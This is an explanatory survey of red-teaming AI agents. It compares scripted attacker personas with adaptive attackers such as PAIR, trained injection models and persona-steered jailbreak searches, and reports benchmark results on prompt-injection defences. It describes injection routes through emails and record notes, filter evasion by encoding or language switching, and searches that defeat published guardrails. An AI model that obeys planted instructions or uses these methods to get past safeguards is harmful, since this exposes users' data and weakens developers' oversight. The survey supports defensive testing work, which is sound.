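# Scripted adversary personas and adaptive attackers in testing AI agent guardrails

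## What agent guardrails are and how they are tested

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to search a database, send an email or move money. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an agent from taking a harmful or unauthorised action. Developers build some guardrails into the model through training and put others around it, such as filters on the text that reaches the model, limits on the tools it may use, or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. Companies test these guardrails by attacking their own agents, a practice called red teaming.

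Many such tests use scripted personas, which are hand-written attackers with a fixed identity, goal and set of lines or tactics, such as an angry customer who wants a refund or a stranger posing as an administrator. The persona stays the same whatever the agent answers. In static replay, which is simpler still, testers send a stored set of attack texts unchanged to each system. An adaptive attacker, which can be a person, a model or an algorithm, uses the agent's earlier responses to choose or write the next attack. Testers have also borrowed two older methods from software security, fuzzing and attack trees. Fuzzing mutates inputs automatically in large numbers and keeps those that produce new or promising behaviour. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative routes and required steps.

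### The agent loop and two kinds of attacker

An agent works in a loop. The model starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes its job and limits, along with the user's request and a list of tools. It then writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes another call, repeating this until it replies to the user.

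An AI office assistant might read email, look up customer records and send messages. When an employee asks it to answer the morning's email, it opens the inbox, finds a question about a late order, looks up the customer and sends a reply. Much of what the model reads during this task comes from neither the developer nor the employee. A customer wrote the email, and the notes in the customer's record may quote older emails.

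All of this reaches the model as text, and LLMs have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. An employee might try to talk the office assistant into opening records the employee has no right to see. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider who never speaks to the agent but plants text in something it will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's safety report, published with its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, describes a case with a similar assistant. An email carries hidden text, and when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards a month of internal messages to a stranger. The attacker does not have to pick a victim, because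 the same email works on every inbox whose agent follows the hidden text.

A guardrail facing a malicious user has to work out what that user is allowed to have, while one facing planted text has to stop a stranger from using an honest user's authority. Researchers often test the two cases separately. *StepGuard* (2026), which proposes a model that checks an agent's actions, uses one benchmark of openly malicious requests, AgentHarm, and others in which the attack arrives through the agent's tools. A persona that chats with the agent imitates a malicious user. To imitate an outsider, a tester also has to write the planted text and put it where the agent will read it, such as in an email in the user's inbox.

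### Where each guardrail sits

The office assistant has an input filter, a tool-permission rule and a human approval step for some actions, on top of whatever resistance the model learned in training.

An input filter scans a tool's results, such as incoming emails, before they reach the model, and blocks or flags text that looks like an instruction. It fails when an attacker disguises an instruction in a way that the model understands but the filter does not recognise. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated attacks, lists encoding and switching languages among the techniques for doing this. A filter can also fail by flagging harmless text. When Debenedetti and colleagues added an off-the-shelf injection detector to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

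A tool-permission rule applies later, after the model has written a tool call and before the software runs it. The practitioner alokrm, in *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, recommends that application code fix the permitted resources and outputs before the model reads any outside content, so that a request to summarise a ticket never includes permission to send mail. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a rough version of this idea, in which the model first picks the tools its task needs and can then use only those. Attackers reached their goal in only 7.5% of cases. The restriction does not help when the tools required for the honest task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. For example, an office assistant that answers customers needs a tool for sending messages, and planted text can get it to use that tool to mail a customer's record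 to the wrong person.

The last guardrail is human approval. The employee might have to confirm every message to an address outside the company. If the confirmation box shows a summary written by the model, the employee may approve a harmless description of a call that actually contains a different recipient. alokrm therefore advises developers to tie each approval to the exact operation, including its arguments and destination, and to store the approval where the model cannot write to it. This does not help if the employee has so many messages to approve that they stop reading them.

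Layered guardrails should be harder to defeat. Anthropic combines a filter on incoming data with a classifier that can block outgoing tool calls, and argues that an attacker would have to defeat each independently. But a guardrail against one danger can also increase exposure to another. In Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1, a separate classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Injection attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the older model handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A tester who examined each guardrail alone would have missed this effect.

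### AgentDojo

Many experiments on planted text use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings with working tools and stored data: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A user task is an honest request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The original version had 629 pairs, including 240 in the workspace from 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks. The version that Damianakis and Psounis used has 949 pairs, 560 of them in the workspace.

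*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes tests in which the attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have left it, inside the body of an email or a file. After each run, a program checks the simulated data to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money. Another program checks whether the agent completed the user's own task, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. Testers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot complete it even then, its failure to do so under attack cannot be credited to the guardrail.

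AgentDojo includes a fixed attack template, but its developers also intended it for adaptive attacks, and testers can plug in any procedure that takes a goal and returns text. In 2024, the template succeeded against GPT-4o in 92% of the Slack cases. It never succeeded on one travel goal that required two unrelated actions, booking an expensive hotel and sending out the user's personal details. Newer models resist the template much better. Damianakis and Psounis found that it succeeded on 10.4% of the pairs with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B and on 4.1% of a sample of 97 pairs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

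AgentDojo is good for comparing fixed attack texts with adaptive ones, but no persona talks to the agent in these tests, so the results apply to scripted personas only by analogy. A scripted persona is also a fixed attack, but it comes through the chat window and may run over several turns.

### What a success rate depends on

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A "case" can mean a single attempt or a whole scenario. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios for the office assistant and makes 5 attempts at each, and 4 of the 100 attempts succeed, each in a different scenario. The success rate per attempt is 4/100, or 4%. ASR@k is the share of scenarios broken at least once within *k* attempts, so ASR@5 is 4/20, or 20%. If all four successes had been in the same scenario, the rate per attempt would still be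 4%, but ASR@5 would be 1/20, or 5%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the expected ASR@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for 4% and five attempts gives 18.5%. Real attacks are less uniform. Anthropic reports a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, in which 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance, practically every scenario would have had a success within 200 attempts, but nine had none. Some scenarios were therefore much easier to attack than others, and neither published figure could have been calculated from the other.

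Reports should therefore state the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets, alongside every rate. The number of tries is a crude measure of effort, though. When Damianakis and Psounis gave two attack programs the same amount of computing, one could make 529 attempts per scenario and the other could make 32.

The attacker's strength affects the success rate at least as much. For Anthropic's coding test, the security company Gray Swan supplied an attacking program that it had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each, the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, and at least one attempt succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

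It also describes a particular set of attacks. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* gave Claude Opus 5's attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Anthropic's September report gave 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it now ran with the classifiers that hand some requests to an older model. The higher rates therefore don't by themselves show that Opus 5 had become easier to attack.

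A test also needs a judge to decide what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program or another LLM. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as an imperfect stand-in for the criterion that testers care about. A judge could apply a rule with perfect accuracy and still measure nothing of interest, as in the paper's example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. The paper is about chat models, where the evidence is the reply. An agent's reply can mislead, since the office assistant may return a polite summary after it has sent the records away. For this reason Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, an adaptive testing system from Microsoft Research, judge tool-using agents on the record of their actions as well as on their text. They found that different LLM judges mostly agreed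 on whether a test had failed but agreed less on how serious the failure was. AgentDojo avoids LLM judges because an injection good enough to take over the agent might take over the judge too.

Finally, tests differ in what the attacker knows. Debenedetti and colleagues varied this on GPT-4o. An attack text succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it named neither the model nor the user, and in 47.7% when it named both correctly. Using the wrong user's name cut the success rate to 23.2%, and using the wrong model's name lowered it about as much. A scripted fake administrator whose name matches nobody in the company may fail for the same reason, in which case testers would wrongly credit the guardrail for a failure caused by the script.

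Adaptive attackers in published tests tend to be given a lot of information. The program that Damianakis and Psounis built receives the user's current task and, after every attempt, the agent's visible actions and a verdict on whether the attack worked, though it never receives the system prompt or a list of the defences. Real outsiders rarely have any of the information this program receives, and each failed attempt risks exposing them. Anthropic describes similar conditions in its own testing as deliberately permissive. Success rates from such tests are useful for finding weaknesses but much less useful for predicting how often real attacks will succeed.

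### What coverage can count

A success rate does not show how varied the successful attacks were. Testers describe variety in terms of coverage, the share of a stated list that the tests exercise. Some lists contain techniques for building an attack. Damianakis and Psounis use a catalogue of 34 and count a technique only once it has broken the target. Other lists contain harmful outcomes. The guide to Strands Agents' *Red teaming* tool lists seven, including leaking sensitive data, sending it out through a tool and breaking a business rule. The tool spreads its test cases across these outcomes, so an outcome counts as covered once a tester has tried to cause it, even if the attempt fails. A third kind of list contains routes through the system, such as the chat window, an incoming email, a customer record or a shared file. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines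 these routes and reports tests of 13 models in AgentDojo on two attack surfaces, run to find out whether comparisons between models on one surface hold on the other.

A set of tests can cover one list well and the next badly. If a dozen personas each pursued a different harm by typing into the office assistant's chat window, they would cover most of the outcomes but only one route. They would never test the input filter on incoming email, so the company would learn nothing about that filter even if all twelve personas failed. A clean run also has general limits, and Strands Agents regard it as evidence and not a guarantee.

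How much of each list can a fixed set of hand-written attackers cover? When an adaptive attacker, a fuzzer or an attack tree finds a failure that the set missed, is that because it learned from the agent's responses, made more attempts, or started from a better list?

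## The case for scripted adversary personas

A scripted persona starts as a written profile of the attacker's identity and goal, what the attacker can reach and already knows, which tactics to try, and when to stop. Security planners use a similar format. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the profile into motivations, goals, skills and "misuse cases", which are ways the attacker could abuse the system. Mead's example is Mike, a former contractor who once installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and is bitter because the local authority wouldn't hire him. Mike knows the control software and the radio protocols. His misuse cases begin with stealing a control computer and end with radio commands that release sewage into parks and rivers. Mead modelled him on Vitek Boden, who did much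 the same thing in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

For the office assistant, a tester might write a persona named Martin, a salesman in his last week before joining a competitor. He wants the contact details and order histories of his colleagues' customers. He has an ordinary employee login, so he can use the chat window and add notes to customer records, but company rules restrict him to his own accounts. He knows his manager's name and that the assistant can look up records and send email, but he hasn't seen its system prompt. He first asks outright, then claims that his manager approved the request as part of a handover, then asks for the records one at a time with an innocent reason for each. The test ends when the assistant gives him a record from outside his accounts or sends one to an address he names, or after ten messages.

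Small choices in the profile affect the result. If the tester stops at the first refusal, Martin never gets to his later tactics. If the tester looks only for customer details in the chat, a run where the assistant emails the file and replies "done" will count as a pass. The manager's name should also match someone in the test data, because a wrong name made the injections in AgentDojo much weaker.

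### Three uses of the word "persona"

The simplest way to run Martin is with fixed lines, which the tester writes in advance and sends in order, whatever the assistant answers. This is static replay spread over several turns, so if the assistant asks Martin which customer he means, his next line may make no sense.

A tester can instead give the profile to an LLM and have it play Martin. The LLM writes the messages and answers the assistant's questions, but Martin's identity, goal and permitted tactics stay the same, and nothing carries over between conversations. This is still a scripted persona, though a borderline one. Martin becomes an adaptive attacker if the LLM is allowed to invent a new tactic after a refusal.

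Researchers also use "persona" for a character that steers an automated search. A program writes attacks in the character's voice, scores the target's answers, and bases new attacks on the ones that did best. The character influences the wording and sometimes the tactic. The search is adaptive even when a person wrote the character by hand and never changes it. Much of the experimental evidence on personas comes from such searches, so it doesn't show how well a script would have done.

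### What a fixed cast is good for

A fixed cast lets testers compare versions. If a company updates the office assistant and sends Martin's lines again, the attacker is the same both times. An adaptive attacker may have changed too, as it did when Gray Swan trained a stronger program to attack Fable 5.1.

The comparison still needs enough runs, because the agent's answers vary. Suppose Martin succeeds in 6 of 20 runs against the old version and 1 of 20 against the new one. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time.

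Persona tests also produce findings that managers with no security training can understand. They can follow how a departing salesman got his colleagues' customer list by claiming to have approval, and see which rule failed. There is a little evidence that personas also make testing more accessible. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 professional testers of AI systems use a tool in which a model rewrites test prompts in the voice of a character the tester describes. All 11 described writing personas as a natural way to contribute, and several found the work more approachable than usual. The researchers suggest that companies could adapt the customer profiles their marketing and design teams already have. But they recruited specialists through their own contacts, and they didn't test whether managers understand persona findings better than others.

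Cost may matter more than either of these. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (2023), a paper on security analysis, defends lightweight methods, including card decks and role-playing games, partly because companies often settle for no analysis at all. It also disputes the belief that the last day of a security review is worth as much as the first. By that reasoning, a company that has never tested its assistant might learn a good deal from an afternoon of testing with Martin, even if a month of the same testing would teach it little more.

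Finally, writing personas makes testers think about insiders and about people who mean no harm. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send "the Miller contract" to Miller, but the company has two customers named Miller and the assistant sends it to the wrong one. The guardrail has failed, but an automated search that starts from a list of harmful requests is unlikely to find the failure, because the request is harmless. One participant in the study by Deng and colleagues similarly distinguished testing for intentional attacks from testing for what can go wrong in everyday use. In ordinary software design, Schooley and San Nicolas-Rocca (2025), in *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus*, found that considering users alongside attackers could make a threat assessment more comprehensive (*imperitus* is Latin for "inexperienced").

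A tester can also give an automated search an insider's goal or an accident to reproduce. The argument for personas is that having to imagine an attacker helps people think of cases they would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested a version of this claim, but not on AI agents.

### Persona non grata

Threat modelling is a planning exercise in which people list the ways someone could attack a system, preferably before building it. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) writes that when software collects health and financial data, the need to protect it can seem so obvious that many teams do only a cursory analysis and write generic requirements. Designers already used personas to keep real customers in mind. A persona non grata, or unwelcome person, applies the same technique to a user who behaves in unwanted and possibly malicious ways.

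The Software Engineering Institute compared the method with two others in 2015 and 2016. STRIDE, which Microsoft uses, is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as spoofing an identity or tampering with data, that a team applies to the parts of a system. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a deck of cards that a team uses to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods and about the harm to people. More than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two test systems, an aircraft maintenance application or a drone system, then did the same with another method and the other system. The researchers checked how many of the threat types identified by professionals each team found, and how often teams using the same method reported the same threat.

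Mead gives results for 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using persona non grata. The persona teams were the most consistent, so a threat one team found was likely to be on the others' lists. They also reported fewer false positives, according to *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, a Carnegie Mellon University blog post about the research. But they tended to find only a subset of the threat types. The Security Cards teams together found almost every type, but they also reported many false positives, and their results varied a lot between teams. STRIDE produced few false positives, but its results seemed to depend on who was in the team. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

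The study gives some support to the claim that personas focus people's attention, and less to the claim that they widen it. The consistency is useful to a company that wants two teams to reach the same conclusions, but it also suggests that a second team would miss much of what the first one missed. The low number of false positives may partly result from this narrow focus because, as Mead points out, threats outside the professionals' list could have been false positives or just unusual.

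The institute found that no method was clearly best and designed a hybrid, in which Security Cards supply the initial ideas and personas help the team discard attacks that no plausible attacker would carry out. These were paper exercises, with no attacks on a running system. They are most relevant when a tester is deciding which attackers to write.

### Personas that steer a search

Two related papers have measured what personas add to automated attacks on LLMs. Both start from RainbowPlus, a program that has an LLM rewrite harmful requests in various attack styles, such as misspelling or a historical setting, and searches for successful prompts that differ from one another. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a persona to the rewriting instructions. They wrote two "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a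 stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor) by hand. In other runs, an LLM proposed a new persona for each request, scored how well it suited that request, and kept it if it scored at least as well as the current one.

The 2025 paper used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, with 2,000 rewritten prompts for each condition. The 2026 paper repeated the comparison on six targets from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. A higher diversity score in the table means the prompts repeat one another's words less.

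| Personas added to the search | ASR, GPT-4o (2025) | Diversity (2025) | Mean ASR, six models (2026) | Diversity (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Fixed political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Fixed historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Fixed stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Fixed yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.633 |
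| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fixed experts raised the success rate in both papers and made the prompts more repetitive. The fixed ordinary users helped slightly against GPT-4o, but across six models they did worse than no persona. Only the generated characters improved success and diversity in both papers. The effect of any one character on diversity looks unreliable, since the yoga instructor scored well below the baseline in 2025 and above it in 2026.

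The best single character was the historical revisionist, who sets a harmful request in an earlier era. RainbowPlus already had an attack style that did this, so the technique may explain the revisionist's success. In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that a stated motive and matching skills raise the success rate, whereas age, job and family situation mostly vary the wording. With only four handwritten characters, this is a hypothesis, but a result in the 2025 paper fits it. When Deng and colleagues removed RainbowPlus's own rewriting instructions and left only the generated personas of ordinary users, the success rate fell to 8%, below the 11% for RainbowPlus with no personas.

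Among the 11 practitioners in the 2026 study, those who made more edits to their persona-based prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The participant who wrote the most personas made only three further edits and never succeeded. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions, and they all used the persona tool last, after practising with other methods. The researchers also noticed that participants who wrote in the first person held back from harmful content more than those who wrote about an invented third person, which is a reason to make the attacker someone like Martin rather than a version of oneself.

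*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method, PCAP, builds on a search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round of TAP, an attacking model writes three variations on each surviving prompt, an evaluator scores the target's answers, and the program keeps the ten best prompts. The search runs for up to ten rounds, and the attacking model's input includes the scores of its earlier prompts. PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel. Each has its own LLM-written character, two "strategy cards" that describe attack techniques, and a version of the harmful goal reworded to suit the character.

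With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, success on 50 harmful goals against GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 57% with TAP to 97% with PCAP. The number of successful prompts per goal also rose, from 0.72 to 2.98 for Llama. Morasso and colleagues base their claim of 2 to 6 times more diverse prompts on this count, which doesn't measure variety. Their evidence for variety is that PCAP's successes were spread more evenly over the techniques, while TAP's relied heavily on role-play.

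Most of the gain in success rate came from the strategy cards. Adding them to TAP without personas raised Llama's success rate by 34.7 percentage points, compared with 37 to 40 for the full method. Adding personas without cards mainly produced more successful prompts per goal. The wording of the attacker's instructions also mattered. TAP's instructions give the attacker a stock opening sentence to make the target produce. With that sentence left in and Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker, PCAP succeeded on 81.2% of goals, below the 88.7% reported for plain TAP. Removing the sentence raised PCAP's rate to 98.7%.

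PCAP also made more attempts. Llama's queries to the target rose from 56 to 90 per goal, a modest price for four times as many successful prompts. Granite's rose from 37 to 169 for not quite twice as many, so it found fewer successes per query than TAP had. (Martin's script, by comparison, takes at most ten messages.)

In one of the PCAP tests, Morasso and colleagues tested their prompts against two safety filters, the kind of guardrail that companies put around an agent. Of the 437 prompts written by Llama that had worked on GPT-OSS 120B, 418 also got past Llama Guard 3 and 379 got past Granite Guardian 3.3.

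The targets in these three papers were all chat models, not tool-using agents, and an attack succeeded if the model wrote something unsafe. A search also rewrote the personas' lines, even when the characters themselves were fixed. The papers are therefore good evidence that a character can help an adaptive search, but not that Martin, with scripted lines, would find the same weaknesses in an office assistant.

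### Changing the speaker without changing the attack

Suppose the company adds two more personas, a fake administrator and an anxious new employee who says the manager told her to get the file. Both use the chat window to claim authority they don't have, and both want the assistant to look up a customer record and show it to them. Their dialogue would read quite differently from Martin's, but they test the guardrails with the same approach as his second tactic. If the assistant resists all three personas, the company has learned little more than it would have from one.

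Follow-up research on persona non grata contains an example of the same overlap. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (2017) proposed collecting personas from many people, and Mead describes a study in which 108 students, in teams of three or four, wrote attackers for a drone system. In one of Mead's diagrams, an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, a deceitful member of the drone fleet, a hacker who wants recognition and an activist all target the lead drone, several of them by interfering with its communications or taking control of it. The diagram groups threats by target, so it can't show how common such overlap was, but the researchers included a check for redundancy when they merged the students' personas.

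Testers can also send a character's messages through the wrong entry point. If an angry customer can reach the office assistant only by email, typing the complaint into the chat window tests the assistant as if the customer were an employee and skips the mail filter. The characters' requests also determine which tools get tested. If every character only asks to see a record in the chat, the assistant never tries to send outside email, so the approval step for it goes untested.

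Martin alone could test several attack routes. He can add notes to customer records, so instead of attacking the assistant directly, he could leave an instruction in a note and wait for a colleague to ask the assistant about that customer. The assistant would then read the instruction while working with the colleague's permissions. This would test indirect injection with the same attacker and goal as the direct attack.

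A persona's profile can therefore include the technique, the entry point and the tools that the attack needs, much as Mike's misuse cases list the equipment he steals and the alarms he disables. Five techniques, four entry points and three tool routes make 60 combinations, and a dozen personas that each try one can cover at most 12. Choosing which 12 requires knowledge of how the assistant works, which Martin's biography doesn't provide.

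## The case for adaptive attackers

Suppose the company fixes the weakness Martin found by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to ignore claims that a manager has approved a request. Martin's second tactic now fails. A real departing salesman would notice the refusal and try something else, perhaps hiding an instruction in a customer note. Martin moves on to his third tactic and then stops, so the company mostly learns that the fix blocks the attack it was written for.

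Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and then chooses an attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of LLM guardrails have neglected this assumption. Many researchers test a new guardrail with a published collection of attacks that worked on some earlier model. A low success rate shows that the guardrail stops those attacks, but a real attacker can use others. Image recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier with defences against pictures altered to fool a classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how they kept proposing defences tested only against fixed, fairly weak attacks, and how stronger attacks promptly defeated those defences.

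Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes candidate attacks, tries them and scores the results, keeps the best, and uses them to write the next batch. If the attacker learns only whether an attack succeeded, and none has yet, every failure gets the same score and the search is little better than guessing. But an attacker who can see that the office assistant opened the customer's record but didn't email it knows which part of the attack to keep.

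### A model that revises its own attacks

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a simple version of this loop called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacking model receives a harmful goal, some examples and a suggested approach (role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority). It writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge checks whether the answer fulfils the goal. If it doesn't, the program returns the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacking model, which writes an assessment of its progress and a new prompt. The attacking model has access to the whole exchange so far, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each, a maximum of 90 attempts.

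On 100 harmful goals, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4 and 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, while ten popular jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online averaged 3% and 17%. The comparison favours PAIR, because the templates' figure is an average over ten separate attacks and PAIR could keep trying. PAIR did badly against models with extensive safety training, succeeding on 4% of goals with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. It was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and further rounds added less and less.

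PAIR attacked chat models without tools. *IterInject* (2026) uses similar feedback for indirect injection attacks on agents. It starts from 27 attack strategies that other researchers drew from public red-teaming contests. The attacking model receives a structured diagnosis of each failed attempt, and the program revises its set of starting strategies as patterns emerge in the failures.

### Training an attacker

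The attacking model in PAIR can read its earlier attempts, but its weights never change. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of attack that earned a reward. RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, does this for prompt injection. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on making agents more resistant, used RL-Hammer with a Llama model as the attacker. The model wrote eight versions of an injection for the same case and tried each on the target. The training algorithm then favoured the versions that scored above the group's average.

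This method stalls against a strong target. If all eight versions fail, they all score zero, none is above average and the attacker learns nothing. *PISmith* (2026) explains that RL-Hammer deals with this by also training on easier targets. In the *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* runs, success against the real target counted three times as much as success against a weaker model. If two of the eight versions fool only the weaker model and the rest fail, those two score 1 each against an average of 0.25, so training favours them. If a later version fools both models, it scores 4 and training favours it more strongly. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each target on 310 cases and measured its success on 100 others. An attacker like this learns mostly before the test, from the target's responses to other cases, whereas PAIR learns during the test.

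OpenAI has trained attackers on a much larger scale. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one that looks for ways to attack the company's browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general attacker that trains against a varied group of defending models. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an injection, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models train at the same time and are rewarded both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As they improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards and it has to find new ones. The paper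 calls this the largest documented training run devoted to LLM safety.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could attack systems it hadn't trained on by copying the scenarios from an earlier public contest in indirect injection. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. A second test targeted an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to have a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

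GPT-Red's training seems to have helped. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to act as the attacker. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists attackers that work differently.

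### Human red teamers

People go through the same four steps less systematically. They can read an agent's reply, guess why an attack failed and try an idea that nobody had programmed into a search. Gray Swan pays them to do this in public contests on its website, the Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled participants in the first contest, in September 2024, could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

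Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, because the attacker may have to set up a web page or plant text in an image. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched an indirect injection contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

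### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, used all of these approaches on 12 published defences.

Three of the defences change the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that scan text for attacks.

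The remaining two defenses rely on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains an injection. MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary, runs the agent again, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

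Developers had mostly tested these defences with fixed attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence, and most reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers also tried some adaptive and optimised attacks, and still reported that the detector missed almost none.

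For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, from four families:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording would make a harmful answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable on LLMs and used one only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trained an attacking model on the defended system. In each session the attacker had five tries and saw the output and score after each.
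- **Search** kept a varied pool of attacks. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts and wrote new ones, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10.
- **Human red teaming** took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested four of the defences on models that couldn't call tools. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, making the model do a different task from the one the user had requested, such as spotting spam instead of analysing sentiment. The model did the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. Data Sentinel had blocked everything early in training, but the attacker then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them, so a tester who stopped early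 would have thought the defence worked.

The tests of the other eight defences are more relevant to the office assistant, because they used agents with tools. They covered 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace settings. Each cell below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed template, then that of the search. MetaSecAlign appears as a column because it is a model, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection.

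| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
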